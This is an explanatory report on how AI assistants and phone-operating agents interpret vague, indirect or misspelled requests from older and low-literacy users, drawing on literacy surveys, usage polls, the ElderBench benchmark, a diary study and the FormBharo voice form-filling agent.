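# Inferring intent from older and low-literacy users of AI assistants

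## What the assistant has to infer, and for whom

An AI assistant, such as Siri, Alexa or ChatGPT, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for people who speak or type to it in ordinary language. People often leave out details the program needs. Suppose someone tells their phone, "Send Maria the picture from Sunday." A friend who was there on Sunday would know what to do, but the words alone don't specify which Maria, which picture or which app. The phone's contacts may include a sister called Maria and a Maria at the pharmacy, and the owner may have taken five pictures that day. The picture could go by text message, WhatsApp or email. That makes 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 different actions that fit the request. If the owner doesn't care which app is used, three of them would be acceptable.

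Intent here means the outcome the person wants, such as getting a particular photo to a particular Maria. Engineers who build voice assistants often use the word more narrowly, to mean the label for the function a request calls for, such as "send photo". A system can get that label right and still send the photo to the pharmacy instead of Maria.

A request is underspecified when it leaves out something the assistant needs to do what the person wants, as this one leaves out the app. It is ambiguous when it has two or more possible meanings. "Maria" could be either of two people, and "from Sunday" could describe a picture the owner took on Sunday or one somebody sent that day. The distinction isn't always sharp, since the five pictures could go under either heading, but it has some practical use. An ambiguous word gives the assistant a short list of meanings to choose from, while a missing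 detail may have an obvious default, such as the app the owner always uses to write to Maria, or no default at all.

The assistant has three ways to fill a gap. It can ask a clarifying question to learn what the person meant before it answers or acts, such as "Your sister Maria, or Maria at the pharmacy?" It can assume the person means the Maria they write to every day and go ahead. Or it can look for the answer in personal context, the data about the person that it can consult (contacts, calendar, messages, photos and past conversations). A message from the sister on Sunday evening asking for "the one with the cake" would show both which Maria and which picture the person meant. The assistant can also combine these methods. For example, looking through the photos might cut five candidates to two and leave one easy question. The best choice depends largely on how much harm a wrong guess would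 do, compared with the bother of being asked.

Making assumptions can lead to paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. An assistant does this if it holds the picture back because it judges the owner too trusting. Looking things up can lead to privacy overreach, where an assistant goes through more messages and photos than the request warrants, or takes information out of the setting it came from (the concern of the theory of contextual integrity). Some older people share the privacy worry. In *Navigating the World of AI*, from AARP, the American membership organisation for people over 50, one man feared that AI would "share information with people we don't want to have it."

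### From speech to action

Several stages lie between the spoken sentence and the sent picture. Each can fail separately, and how it fails depends on the kind of assistant. A command-based voice assistant matches speech to a fixed set of functions, as Alexa did before it used language models. A language-model assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. It can follow a conversation and handle requests in the user's own words. A phone-operating agent, also called a GUI (graphical user interface) agent in papers, is a model that taps, types and swipes on a phone to carry out a request. Products combine these types. A phone-operating agent usually contains a language model, and a language-model assistant may still use fixed functions for timers and alarms.

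The first stage turns sound into text. All three kinds can use the same speech recogniser, in which case they start from the same errors. The recogniser may turn "Maria" into "Mario", or treat a pause as the end of the sentence and cut off "from Sunday". A command-based assistant then tends to find no match, or the wrong one. A language model can often use the rest of the sentence to work out that "the picture from some day" meant "Sunday", but it can also guess at a mistake when it should have asked the user. Some language-model assistants skip the transcript and process the audio directly. Typing avoids speech recognition but requires spelling, so it doesn't help someone who finds writing hard.

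The assistant then has to interpret the request. A command-based assistant looks for a known function and fills in its slots, such as the recipient (Maria) and the date (Sunday). It drops anything that has no slot, so the person has to know roughly what the designers expected to hear. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 72 papers, cites work by Pradhan and colleagues in which older adults often struggled to remember or find the specific voice commands. People using a language-model assistant mostly don't need to know such commands. It can handle "My sister wants that photo, the one from when we all had lunch" about as well as a tidier request. But a language model will usually produce some interpretation of almost anything, and one that includes a wrong guess can sound just as fluent as a correct one.

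An agent that operates a phone is still interpreting the request while it acts. It reads the current screen, as an image or as a list of buttons and text, chooses one step, and then reads the resulting screen. It may learn that there are two Marias only when it opens the contacts, after it has already attached the picture to a half-written message, so any question to the owner comes in the middle of the job.

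The last stage is the action. The command-based assistant calls one function, with whatever confirmation step its designers wrote. A language-model assistant with no connection to the phone can only explain how to send a picture. If developers have connected it to tools, it fills in a function call, much as older assistants fill in slots. The phone-operating agent uses the same screens a person would, so it can handle apps whose makers never prepared for it, and can also press any button a person can, including "Send".

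A breakdown happens when an exchange fails because the assistant misheard, misunderstood or could not do what the person asked. Repair is what either side does to get past it. Breakdowns at different stages can look identical to the user. For example, if someone asks their phone to send Maria a picture and she doesn't receive it, they can't tell whether the phone misheard the name or lacked permission to open the photos.

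### Who the users are

"Older and low-literacy users" covers people with several different difficulties, which can overlap. A retired teacher of 78 may read anything but not know what the share icon does, and so need the assistant to take over the steps. A courier of 35 may send voice notes all day but be unable to read a two-line question on the screen. He needs the assistant to speak, or to show two faces and let him tap one.

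The best figures are for reading literacy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tests it about once a decade in its Survey of Adult Skills, which defines literacy as accessing, understanding, evaluating and reflecting on written texts. The latest round, in 2022–23, covered adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average, 26% scored in the two lowest bands of the scale (17% at Level 1 and 9% below it), according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. The share ranged from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile.

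The level descriptions matter more to a designer than the percentages. Adults at Level 1 can find information on a single page of up to a few hundred words if the page has few distractions and the question's wording closely matches the answer's. Adults below Level 1 can understand a sentence, and most can understand a short, simple paragraph. The tasks they can do require only a single word or phrase as an answer. A typical chatbot reply, several paragraphs long with caveats in the middle, is too difficult for much of this group.

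A second report, the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, uses a broader measure that counts adults who are weak in literacy, numeracy or both. It puts their share at 31%, and at 37% in the United States. These adults typically struggle to follow simple instructions or fill in a basic form. In the OECD's *Do countries face different low skill challenges?*, 64% of the low-skilled group are weak in both areas, 20% in literacy alone and 16% in numeracy alone.

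Some of these people read well in another language. The 2023 round added a short doorstep interview, available in 43 languages, for people who could not take the full test because of a language barrier. They were 1.7% of respondents, and the OECD estimated their scores from their backgrounds, which put almost all of them at the bottom of the scale. Yet 91% of them were born abroad, and 31% had a qualification beyond secondary school. Using their own language would help many of them more than simplifying the English.

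Adults aged 55 to 65 had the lowest average literacy score in every participating country except New Zealand, but scores differ much more by education than by age. The OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information processing skills among adults* reports a 15-point gap between people aged 25–34 and those aged 45–54, on a 500-point scale, and a 76-point gap between graduates and people who did not finish upper secondary school. Age and education are also related, since older people often had less schooling. In France, 33% of adults with low education are over 55, compared with 16% of highly educated adults. A single round of testing can't separate the effects of growing older from those of having gone to school in the 1960s.

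The survey behind these figures stops at 65, so it doesn't cover people of 70 or 80, whom "older adult" usually brings to mind. It also tests reading but not writing, though low literacy in the everyday sense includes difficulty with both. Someone who can just about read a reply may still be unable to type the request.

Digital skill, meaning ease with devices and apps, is a separate matter, and surveys of it mostly rely on self-assessment. In one AARP survey, 64% of older adults believed they had the digital skills to take full advantage of being online. AI is newer to them. In a January 2025 AARP survey, 42% of Americans over 50 called themselves beginners with it, and 7% called themselves advanced. Owning a device is no longer the main obstacle, because smartphone ownership in this age group rose from 55% in 2016 to 90% in 2025.

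Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use information about one's health, and good readers can lack it. The retired teacher, for example, may struggle to understand a hospital discharge letter. Cognitive impairment is a loss of memory, attention or reasoning beyond what ordinary ageing brings, and it ranges from mild forms to dementia. Most people over 65 don't have it. If the owner in the Maria request does, they may forget halfway through which picture it was, or that Maria already has it.

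### How many older adults use AI

In AARP's online survey of 3,838 US adults of all ages, conducted between 9 September and 6 October 2025, 19% of people over 50 used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot, a further 21% were interested and 59% were not. That 19% is a better measure of how many older people talk to a language-model assistant than the 30% from the same survey, which is described only as "AI usage" in AARP's summary and was up from 18% a year earlier. People most readily quote the 30% as part of a rise from 9% in 2023. Press accounts such as The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026) present both numbers as use of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The 9% does appear as a generative AI figure in a slide presentation on the work of OATS, AARP's technology-training affiliate.

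"Over 50" is also too wide a group. In the January 2025 survey, which included 1,148 people aged 50 or older, 47% of those in their fifties said they knew about and used AI and chatbots, compared with 25% of those over 70. The question was worded more loosely than in the autumn survey, which probably explains the higher figures, but Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, also found that use drops with age. Digital Scholarship's *34% of U.S. Adults Have Used ChatGPT* (2025) reports Pew's finding that 58% of adults under 30 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 25% of those aged 50 to 64 and 10% of those 65 and over. Pew asked about chatbots again in February 2026 and published the result as a chart titled *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026).

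OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counts messages instead of people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Helping older adults use AI in everyday life* reported that Americans aged 55 and over were sending a growing share of the country's ChatGPT messages, up from 6%. Message counts have the advantage of recording what people did rather than what they remember doing, but a larger share could mean more older users or the same ones writing more. The notes to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* add that the age figures include only users who stated their age, on accounts that individuals manage. If a grandson types his grandmother's question into his own account, the message is counted under his age group.

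Voice may still be the more common way for older people to use AI assistants. In the January survey, 36% of people over 50 used virtual assistants, and by the autumn about half either used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa or were interested in one.

All the AARP percentages on AI use come from online surveys, and the January survey took 20 minutes. Someone who can barely read a form is unlikely to finish it, so the percentages are weak evidence about older people with low literacy and may well overstate use among older people in general. The research literature has a similar skew. An and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed came from the Global North and recruited older adults who were mainly women and highly educated. Their review covered only work published before 2024, so much of it concerns assistants that could not handle freely worded requests.

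## Read the request as older adults phrase it

Research groups at Fudan University in Shanghai and the University of Illinois Chicago have recently collected the words older people use when they want something done on a phone. For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people aged 59 to 84, 20 of them women, from several parts of China. They explained what a phone-operating agent is and asked what people would have one do, first in their daily routines and then with tasks they found hard or confusing. They gave no task list or sample sentences, so nobody could copy the researchers' phrasing. Of the 251 instructions they collected, they dropped two that no agent could have carried out and turned the other 249 into a test for agents.

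For *Helping the Helper*, Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) ran a diary study in which 27 people aged 60 to 87 sent in questions about their phones and tablets as problems came up. Over up to eight weeks, the participants sent 57 written messages about 34 apps. Neither collection is large, and neither records people talking to a working assistant, but both contain the users' own wording, which is rare in this field.

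### The patterns and how to interpret them

Some people describe a problem without saying what they want done about it. "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it" is one of 48 instructions (19%) that Zhan and colleagues classed as indirect speech, and 11 of those 48 contain no verb for anything a phone could do. AutoGLM, a phone-operating agent, treated a complaint like this as a question to answer, when the person wanted the volume turned up. The assistant has to work out what result the person wants and then which control produces it. Phones have separate volumes for calls, media and ringtones, so it matters what the person was trying to hear. A 62-year-old woman in the diary study was watching a cooking video and wrote that she "can't understand what they're saying". She might need more volume, captions or a translation.

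In 32 instructions (13%), the person used a pointing word, as in "Screenshot this page" or "Add this number to the blacklist". Zhan and colleagues call this referential ambiguity, though most of these requests would be clear to someone looking at the same screen. The assistant needs to see the screen as it was when the person spoke, but opening a chat app to ask for help covers the page they mean. Only nine of the 57 diary messages included a screenshot.

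Older people may rely on pronouns more than younger people. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Hendriks and colleagues in which people told stories from pictures. When older storytellers returned to an earlier topic after a new one had come up, they used more pronouns than younger storytellers, who tended to repeat the noun to avoid confusion. So if someone has mentioned two women and then says "send it to her", the assistant shouldn't assume "her" means the woman mentioned last.

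Missing details were the most common problem in both collections. Zhan and colleagues counted 95 instructions (38%) that had a clear goal but lacked something the agent needed to carry it out. Sharifi and colleagues divided much the same problem into two categories. Thirteen messages left out relevant information, such as whether the writer wanted to cancel a ride in progress or a scheduled one, and 24 lacked critical context, most often the device, the operating system or the app. A 61-year-old woman wrote that she came back to her phone and "it's blown up so huge I can't move it". The phone's screen magnifier, a feature for people with poor sight, could explain this, and so could a single enlarged photo. An assistant running on the phone could look up the model and the open app without asking her, but an assistant on a laptop answering a question about a tablet would need another way to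 find out.

A message may also describe several problems and leave a detail out of only one. A man of 60 reported that his Kindle books weren't syncing between his phone and tablet, that he couldn't download new ones and that the text was too small. He didn't say which device had the small text. The assistant should separate the three problems first, since it can start on the syncing and downloading right away.

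Other messages contain more than the task seems to need. Sharifi and colleagues found nine verbose messages, in which the detail buried the main point, and 12 that were short enough but full of inessential specifics. In one of the 12, a 60-year-old woman needed a statement of her mobile top-ups that the app wouldn't download, and she explained that her son was away and had to claim the money back from his company. Her son's claim is irrelevant to the fault in the app, but it affects which workarounds would help, because an employer probably won't accept a screenshot of her balance. The assistant should find the request first and then use the story to check whether a proposed answer would help.

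Hesitation, repetition and self-correction appeared in 30 instructions (12%). Someone who says "Send the cake picture to Maria, no, to Ana" has changed the recipient and kept everything else. A correction usually overrides the earlier wording, but only for the part it replaces. One of the tested models, Qwen3-VL-Flash, completed none of 12 such tasks with the original wording and five after the researchers tidied it.

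Terms that users make up themselves are rarer and easier to badly misunderstand. People in the diary study called voice commands "tongue", a locked phone "power going off" and dark mode "screen going dark". "Power going off" has a sensible literal meaning, so an assistant that takes it literally will give advice about batteries and chargers to someone whose screen has locked. It's better to treat an odd term as a description of what the person saw, in this case a screen turning black, and to list the phone states that look like that.

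### What ElderBench found

Only 44 of the 249 instructions (18%) fell into the remaining category, clear and explicit. Zhan and colleagues used a language model for the first round of labelling, and its labels agreed with their manual checks about 93% of the time. They then tested five general models that can read screens and four specialised phone-operating agents on the tasks. Completion rates for the nine systems ranged from 22.9% to 49.8%, with Gemini-3-Flash the highest.

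That 49.8% combines two different tests. For 130 tasks, the agents worked in live apps on an emulated phone, and Gemini-3-Flash completed 70%. The other 119 tasks involved apps such as Alipay, WeChat and Taobao, where a mistake could cost money or expose private data. For these, the researchers checked each step against routes that people had recorded beforehand, so an agent that found a workable but unrecorded route would fail. The same model completed 28%. The tasks also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the stricter marking. The four specialised agents were small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and more capable models have come out since, so 49.8% is probably too low for the best agents now.

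The rules also left the agents few ways to deal with a missing detail. Each agent received one instruction and could tap, swipe, type or go back, but could not ask the person anything. Before the live tests, the researchers cleared the search history and removed personalised content, so the agents had little to look up and were left to guess. Zhan and colleagues recommend that agents seek clarification before they act on an uncertain request, which seems right, but an agent would have gained nothing by doing so in their test.

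The researchers reviewed all 63 live tasks that AutoGLM got wrong. They attributed 36 failures (57%) to what they call intent and capability boundaries, 21 (33%) to planning, four to wrong assumptions about the apps or permissions on the phone, and two to misplaced taps or malformed actions. The planning errors included skipping a necessary step, repeating a finished one and carrying on after reaching the goal. The 57% includes more than misunderstood requests. In some of those cases, AutoGLM kept looking for a function the phone didn't offer or wouldn't let it use, and better interpretation alone wouldn't have prevented the failure.

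In the more informative part of the study, the researchers took 100 instructions, in the same proportions as the full set, and rewrote each as a concise, explicit command with the same goal. AutoGLM succeeded on 37 of the original instructions and 61 of the rewritten ones, and Qwen3-VL-Flash's successes rose from 23 to 46. Gains of that size are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for both).

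| Type of instruction | Tasks | AutoGLM, original → rewritten | Qwen3-VL-Flash, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and explicit | 18 | 5 → 9 | 3 → 7 |
| Hesitation or self-correction | 12 | 5 → 7 | 0 → 5 |
| State described instead of an action | 19 | 6 → 12 | 5 → 9 |
| Pointing words | 13 | 5 → 10 | 5 → 7 |
| Missing detail | 38 | 16 → 23 | 10 → 18 |
| All | 100 | 37 → 61 | 23 → 46 |

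The top row casts doubt on the idea that older people's way of speaking caused the failures. Clear instructions had none of the troublesome patterns, yet rewriting helped them about as much as the rest. Both systems gained 22 percentage points on the clear instructions, compared with 24 (AutoGLM) and 23 (Qwen3-VL-Flash) on the other 82. Before any rewriting, both systems did worse on the clear instructions than on the others. With only 18 clear tasks, a couple of different outcomes would change that comparison, so it doesn't prove that the patterns are harmless, but the experiment doesn't show that they are the main problem either.

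The experiment supports the conclusion that these agents work much better when somebody has already interpreted the request. Someone who rewrites "The sound is too low" as a command to raise the volume has made the inference the assistant was supposed to make. If the request is underspecified, the rewriter may also have to supply the missing detail, which gives the agent more information as well as better wording. Even with rewritten requests, AutoGLM failed 39 of the 100 tasks and Qwen3-VL-Flash failed 54.

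The researchers also correlated features of the wording with AutoGLM's success and found weak links. The correlation was -0.15 for leaving out necessary information, -0.12 for describing a state instead of an action, and -0.16 for length, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The kind of task mattered more. Requests to look something up succeeded more often (+0.26), and longer descriptions tended to help with these requests, presumably because they gave the agent more to search for.

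Zhan and colleagues compared the older people's instructions with 201 instructions from MobileWorld, another test for phone agents. The MobileWorld instructions averaged 88 characters and 2.8 verbs, against 16 characters and 1.3 verbs for the older people's, and none of them contained hesitation, pointing words or indirect speech. But MobileWorld's instructions are test specifications, and hardly anyone of any age talks like that. A 25-year-old may well say "I can't hear it" too. The comparison is good evidence that agent developers test on unrealistic language, but it doesn't show how older people differ from younger ones. Finding that out would require the same interviews with younger adults.

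### Reassurance and open-ended questions

One study of phone use did include a younger group. Yu, Parde and Chattopadhyay (2023), in *A Voice Assistant to Help Older Adults Navigate Mobile Interfaces*, summarise work they published at the CHI conference under the title "Where is history", after a question one participant asked. They had 19 older adults explore unfamiliar mobile apps and speak their thoughts aloud whenever something confused them. From the 111 questions that came up, the researchers derived five types:

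- Validation questions check whether a step is right ("Should I click the 'View Cart' option?").
- Directed informational questions come from someone who knows the next step but not which feature does it ("How do I find an address on this map?").
- Undirected informational questions come from someone with no clear idea what to do next ("Which one to choose?").
- Navigational questions ask where a feature is ("Where is history?").
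- Conceptual questions are about how the app works ("Why is it just processing?").

Validation questions were the most common, at 38%, followed by directed questions at 23% and navigational ones at 18%. The older adults asked significantly more validation and directed questions than a group of 12 younger adults did.

Sharifi and colleagues applied the same five types to their diary messages and got a very different distribution. Only four of the 57 messages (7%) asked for validation. The largest group was the 23 undirected messages (40%), which came from people who didn't know what to try next. Debaleena Chattopadhyay worked on both studies, so a difference between research groups probably doesn't explain this.

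The settings probably explain most of the difference. In the earlier study, a researcher was present while people used the app, so it was easy to ask "Should I click this?", and the think-aloud instructions encouraged people to voice every doubt. In the diary study, people had to write a message and wait for the answer. Few people would do that to check a single button; they would press it or give up. Follow-up interviews also showed that many participants asked family or another trusted helper first and wrote to the researchers only if the problem remained, which removed many of the easy questions. The researchers then also recruited through helpers, who brought in 17 of the 27 older participants.

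The same person could therefore bring an assistant either mix of requests, depending on how they reach it. If the assistant listens while they use an app, it should expect many requests for reassurance, and a bare "yes" does little to answer those. Someone who hesitates over "View Cart" may be afraid of buying something by accident, so it helps to add that the button only shows what they have chosen. If people turn to the assistant after giving up, it will get vaguer questions about problems that are harder to diagnose. For this second situation, Sharifi and colleagues later built a system that asks follow-up questions and rephrases the problem.

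Yu and colleagues also tested whether an assistant can act on spoken questions as they stand, using a Wizard-of-Oz study in which a hidden person played the assistant. Fifteen older adults with a median age of 65 did five tasks on two Chicago websites, one for tourism and one for public transport. They could ask a question aloud at any point, and the hidden operator would highlight the relevant part of the screen or add an arrow. Thirteen of the 15 used the assistant. Participants got lost 41 times. They asked a question in 26 of those cases and recovered immediately in 20 of the 26. One participant learned from the highlights that the sites had a search function and used it in later tasks.

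The operator had a prepared list of likely questions for each task, so the result doesn't show that software could have found the right button. It does suggest that older people's questions, however they phrase them, usually contain enough information for a listener who can see the screen. If so, what the question leaves out is often already on the screen, and the person doesn't need to learn to ask better questions.

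### Are older people wordy?

The diary messages had a median length of 65 words, while the ElderBench instructions averaged 16 Chinese characters, or roughly ten English words. Only the diary messages fit the stereotype of the long-winded older person. The two sets differ in language, but they differ more in purpose. The people in China were saying what they wanted a phone to do. The diary writers were explaining a fault to somebody who couldn't see it, often after other attempts had failed, and a good fault report is long at any age. Even so, their messages ranged from 5 to 223 words, and many more of them lacked context (24) than were verbose (9).

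Long, Rohde and Rubio-Fernandez (2020), in *The pressure to communicate efficiently continues to shape language use*, describe thirty years of mixed results on wordiness and digression in older adults' speech. An influential study by James and colleagues found that older adults wandered off topic when telling stories from their own lives but not when describing pictures. Other researchers attribute wordiness to a general difficulty in filtering out irrelevant material, and some of their results extend beyond personal stories. In ordinary dialogue, the average difference in utterance length is small. Jansen et al. compared over 33,000 utterances from each of two age groups and found a mean length of 11.3 words or word-like units for people aged 19 to 29, and 12.1 for those over 50. The standard deviations were 16 and 22, so a speaker's age is almost useless for predicting the length of their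 next utterance.

Designers should expect the same people to give both short commands and long explanations. An assistant that keeps only the first sentence of every long message would lose details that a fault report needs. After a short command such as "make it bigger", the assistant should act without waiting for more detail, because the user will not add any.

### What ageing explains

Sharifi and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to changes in how the ageing brain produces language. One such change is that words become harder to find. According to *Aging Effects on Phonological and Semantic Priming in the Tip-of-the-Tongue*, nearly every day older adults know a word but can't produce it, while this happens to young adults about once a week. Someone who can't recall the word "screenshot" will say "the picture of the page", or just "this".

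Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, also tends to decline. To describe a fault, a person has to remember what they pressed and what the phone did while searching for words, and they could easily forget the name of the app. *Syntactic flexibility and lexical encoding in aging sentence production* reports that older adults also tend to produce fewer complex sentences, although their vocabulary keeps growing.

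That growth doesn't help much with phone vocabulary, because older people learned it late. Rojas, Sandoval and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the “Tip of the Tongue” and “Feeling of Knowing” Phenomena*, tested word retrieval in 60 Chilean adults with an average age of 78. Words that people typically learn later in life were harder to retrieve than early ones, though less so for participants with large vocabularies. Someone born in 1950 would have learned "hotspot" and "dark mode" very late. Applying the result to those terms is an inference, and because the study had no younger group, we can't tell how much of the effect is due to age. Still, the result fits the home-made terms in the diary fairly well.

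Older adults can also have difficulty staying on topic. Hoffman, Loginova and Russell (2018), in *Poor coherence in older people's speech*, analysed 840 speech samples from 60 young and older adults and found the older speakers less coherent. The age difference disappeared once they accounted for how much people knew, how well they could select relevant knowledge, and their general ability to control their thinking. *Reductions in prefrontal activation predict off-topic utterances during speech production* notes that the age difference is largest when people speak from memory or personal experience, and smaller when they describe something in front of them. A person who asks an assistant about a problem while looking at it will therefore probably give a clearer account than one who recalls it later.

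This evidence is too limited to rely on heavily. It comes mostly from laboratory tasks, and neither collection of phone requests links a person's wording to their memory or word-finding ability. Some results also conflict with the general pattern. *Age-related differences in conversational discourse abilities* found that young adults had more trouble finding words in conversation and were more often too vague, perhaps because they were less used to talking about their lives with strangers. The older adults were more tangential. Long and colleagues asked 200 adults aged 19 to 82 to tell someone which shape to look for. Mentioning the colour was not strictly necessary, but it helped the listener in some displays and got in the way in others. Those who were good at switching attention added the colour where it helped, whatever their age.

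Inexperience is the main alternative to slower word-finding as an explanation for these phrasings. Anyone new to a device lacks the words for it, so a 30-year-old with a first smartphone might also call a locked screen "power going off", while a 75-year-old retired programmer probably wouldn't. Inexperience should become less common among older adults as people who grew up with phones age, but slower word-finding won't. Existing studies of phone requests can't separate the two explanations because they recruit older people and rarely record requests from younger beginners.

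### Style follows the person more than the age

Older adults also differ widely from one another. *Strategies and cognitive reserve to preserve lexical production in aging*, a review, cites a study of 50 English speakers aged 54 to 75 in which a third made word-retrieval errors and the whole group split into three profiles.

The best evidence on how older adults phrase requests to a machine comes from *Being Old Doesn't Mean Acting Old* (Wolters, Georgila and colleagues, 2009). In this experiment, 26 people aged 52 to 84 and 24 people aged 18 to 29 booked health appointments by voice. Each person used nine versions of a booking system, all secretly operated by a human, which gave 447 recorded dialogues. The researchers then grouped the speakers statistically by how they talked, without using their ages, and found two groups. "Social" users treated the system like a receptionist. They said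 please and thank you, answered in phrases such as "that's fine", and volunteered times that would or wouldn't suit them. "Factual" users mostly gave the short answers the system was designed for. Over nine bookings, social users spoke about 350 words on average and factual users about 99.

Of the 12 people who clearly belonged to the social group, 11 were older. But more than a third of the older participants belonged to the factual group, and they differed very little from the young people in it (115 words against 92). Among the older participants, neither age, sex, years of education nor scores on four cognitive tests predicted who would be social. But there were only about 20 of them, most of them well educated and from a university's volunteer pool, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect of memory or schooling.

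Bost and Moore (2014), in *An Analysis of Older Users’ Interactions with Spoken Dialogue Systems*, studied recordings from the same Edinburgh project and did find a link with cognition: people with higher scores had shorter dialogues. The two results may be compatible. Bost and Moore's finding is about users overall, and younger people tend both to score higher on several such tests and to speak more briefly, so age could explain part of the link. Bost and Moore also found that older people's dialogues were longer mainly because of polite words, full sentences and extra information relevant to the task. The extra information matters most for interpretation, because much of what sounds superfluous is usable.

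The 2009 system followed a fixed script and couldn't use any information it hadn't prompted for. The factual users adjusted, saying "please" 2.4 times on average in their first three bookings and 0.7 times in their last three. The social users barely changed (4.6 and 4.7). They completed as many bookings as the factual users but were less satisfied and felt less well understood. A language-model assistant can accept "Friday morning would be lovely, but not before ten", so this particular mismatch should matter less today.

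A chatty assistant would not suit everyone over 65, though. The factual older users rather liked the brisk system and rated it as more natural than the younger factual users did. Wolters and colleagues concluded that a system should adapt to how a person talks, regardless of age. This is easy to do, since the first request or two will usually show whether someone says "Volume up" or starts with "Good morning."

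## Understand requests from people who read and write with difficulty

Someone who finds writing hard may type "my dorter is il can you rite to the scool". Each misspelling sounds like the word the writer means, so a language model can usually work out the message. Spelling by ear causes more trouble when it produces a different real word. In "I gave her for tablets", "for" probably means "four", and an assistant that ignores it as a typo misses how many tablets she was given.

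Many people avoid spelling by speaking, either live or in a voice note (a recorded message in a chat app). Speech can also be hard to interpret, because the speaker may mix two languages, use a dialect that the speech recogniser handles badly, answer a form's question with a story, or have a relative do the talking. And if the assistant writes a letter to a school, the person who asked for it can't read it to check it.

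Two recent collections of real conversations leave out most people who read and write with difficulty. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) covers 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but all of them were digitally literate because they were recruited through a website for paid online work. *WaLLM* (Eltigani, Faisal and colleagues, 2025) covers a text-only WhatsApp chatbot with 96 English-speaking users. Even these users made spelling errors in 9% of typed queries, and they left most of the chatbot's wrong answers unchallenged although they could read them. Someone who can't read is even less likely to notice a mistake. Before sending a letter for them, an assistant should read it aloud word for word, because a spoken summary could hide an error.

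People also don't always make requests in the language they understand best. *Challenges in Supporting Exploratory Search through Voice Assistants* (Ma and Liu, 2020) cites research in which low-income users associated English with getting ahead and searched in it instead of their own language. In the WhatsApp study, about 2% of typed queries were in other languages, such as Arabic or Urdu, and the people who sent them first asked whether the chatbot would understand. An assistant could offer the other language before people have to ask.

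### Pictures, speech and keypads

Researchers studied these problems long before language models. *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems* (Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty, 2021) summarises two studies by Indrani Medhi and colleagues. The 2006 study, on text-free interfaces for people who read little or not at all, found that a lack of trust in technology was an obstacle to using them. In the 2011 study, low-literacy and novice users completed the most tasks with graphical interfaces, but those who were comfortable with speech found spoken ones easiest. Medhi and colleagues recommended combining voice and pictures, which still seems right.

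Two telephone studies appear to conflict. Sherwani and colleagues (2009) compared a carefully designed speech interface with an equivalent one in which callers pressed number keys. Both low-literate and literate users completed significantly more tasks by speaking. Patel and colleagues (2010), who ran a voice forum for small farmers in rural India, found that people preferred pressing keys to using low-quality speech recognition.

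Sherwani's result is about completed tasks and Patel's is about preference, which explains part of the conflict. Differences in recogniser quality and design probably explain most of the rest. Key presses don't depend on speech recognition, so they work better when recognition is poor. When recognition is good, speech has the advantage that callers don't have to remember what each number means. Recognisers have improved a lot since those studies, so I wouldn't choose keys for a whole conversation today, but they are still a sensible fallback when the software keeps getting a phone number wrong.

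Aribandi and colleagues also tested their own voice chatbot, which answered farming questions in Hindi. Their five users had little literacy and had never used a voice interface. Each needed two or three tries to get a satisfactory answer, including a woman who had never used a mobile phone. The users liked the versions with a cartoon face and a personal greeting, but they gave every version a low trust rating when it misunderstood them. Five users are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that developers should work on understanding before personality. One difficulty the researchers raise is that a farmer who wants to know how to use fertiliser may ask how to take care of the soil.

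### How a spoken answer becomes a form field

*FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of this process. It describes a voice agent, also called FormBharo ("fill the form" in Hindi), that enrols low-income, Hindi-speaking mothers in a health programme over the phone. The developers are piloting the agent in rural Maharashtra with ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit. When the agent asks how many months pregnant a caller is, she might reply, "The fifth month has started."

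1. The software decides when she has finished. It treats 0.2 seconds of silence as the end of speech and waits another 0.4 seconds before closing the turn. If she stops for longer to count the months, it may start processing half an answer, though it goes back to listening if she speaks again while it is working.
2. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. If it hears "fifth" as another number, every later step works from the wrong number.
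3. A language model extracts the value for the form, which wants a whole number of months. She has completed four months and is in her fifth, so the model has to choose between 4 and 5. Meaning can get lost here even when the recogniser heard every word.
4. Fixed rules check the value. A phone number must have ten digits, for example, and a birth date must be in the past. Both 4 and 5 would pass. If a value fails, the agent asks again. After a set number of failures it skips some fields, but for others, including the caller's district, it ends the call. A woman whose district the recogniser can't handle could lose the whole enrolment.
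5. The rules pick the next question, a second language model words it and a synthetic voice speaks it. An earlier mistake can send the call down the wrong branch. If the agent records that a pregnant caller isn't pregnant, it asks for the name of her recently born child.

To measure the losses, Dalmia and colleagues had five women record scripted answers for five invented callers, under ideal conditions and then with background noise, a different microphone distance or a different speaking pace. They assembled the recordings into 960 simulated calls and tested 11 language models. Given perfect transcripts, nine of the 11 filled in more than 98% of the fields correctly. When speech recognisers transcribed the recordings instead, median accuracy fell to between 85.5% and 91.8%, depending on which of three recognisers was used. Most of the loss in this test therefore came from speech recognition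 errors.

A stronger language model didn't make up for transcription errors. GPT-5.5 extracted answers best from perfect transcripts, at 99.8%, but completed only 89.4% of fields correctly from the output of the speech recogniser the team chose. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the team chose to deploy with that recogniser, got 92.5%, leaving about one field in 13 wrong. On a form with ten answers, that averages three wrong fields in every four calls.

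Real calls are probably harder than the simulated ones. The scripted answers were well formed, with no self-corrections and no phrases like "the fifth month has started". Each simulated call had only one kind of disturbance, so nobody spoke quickly in a noisy room. The speakers were all between 18 and 35, so older voices were left out.

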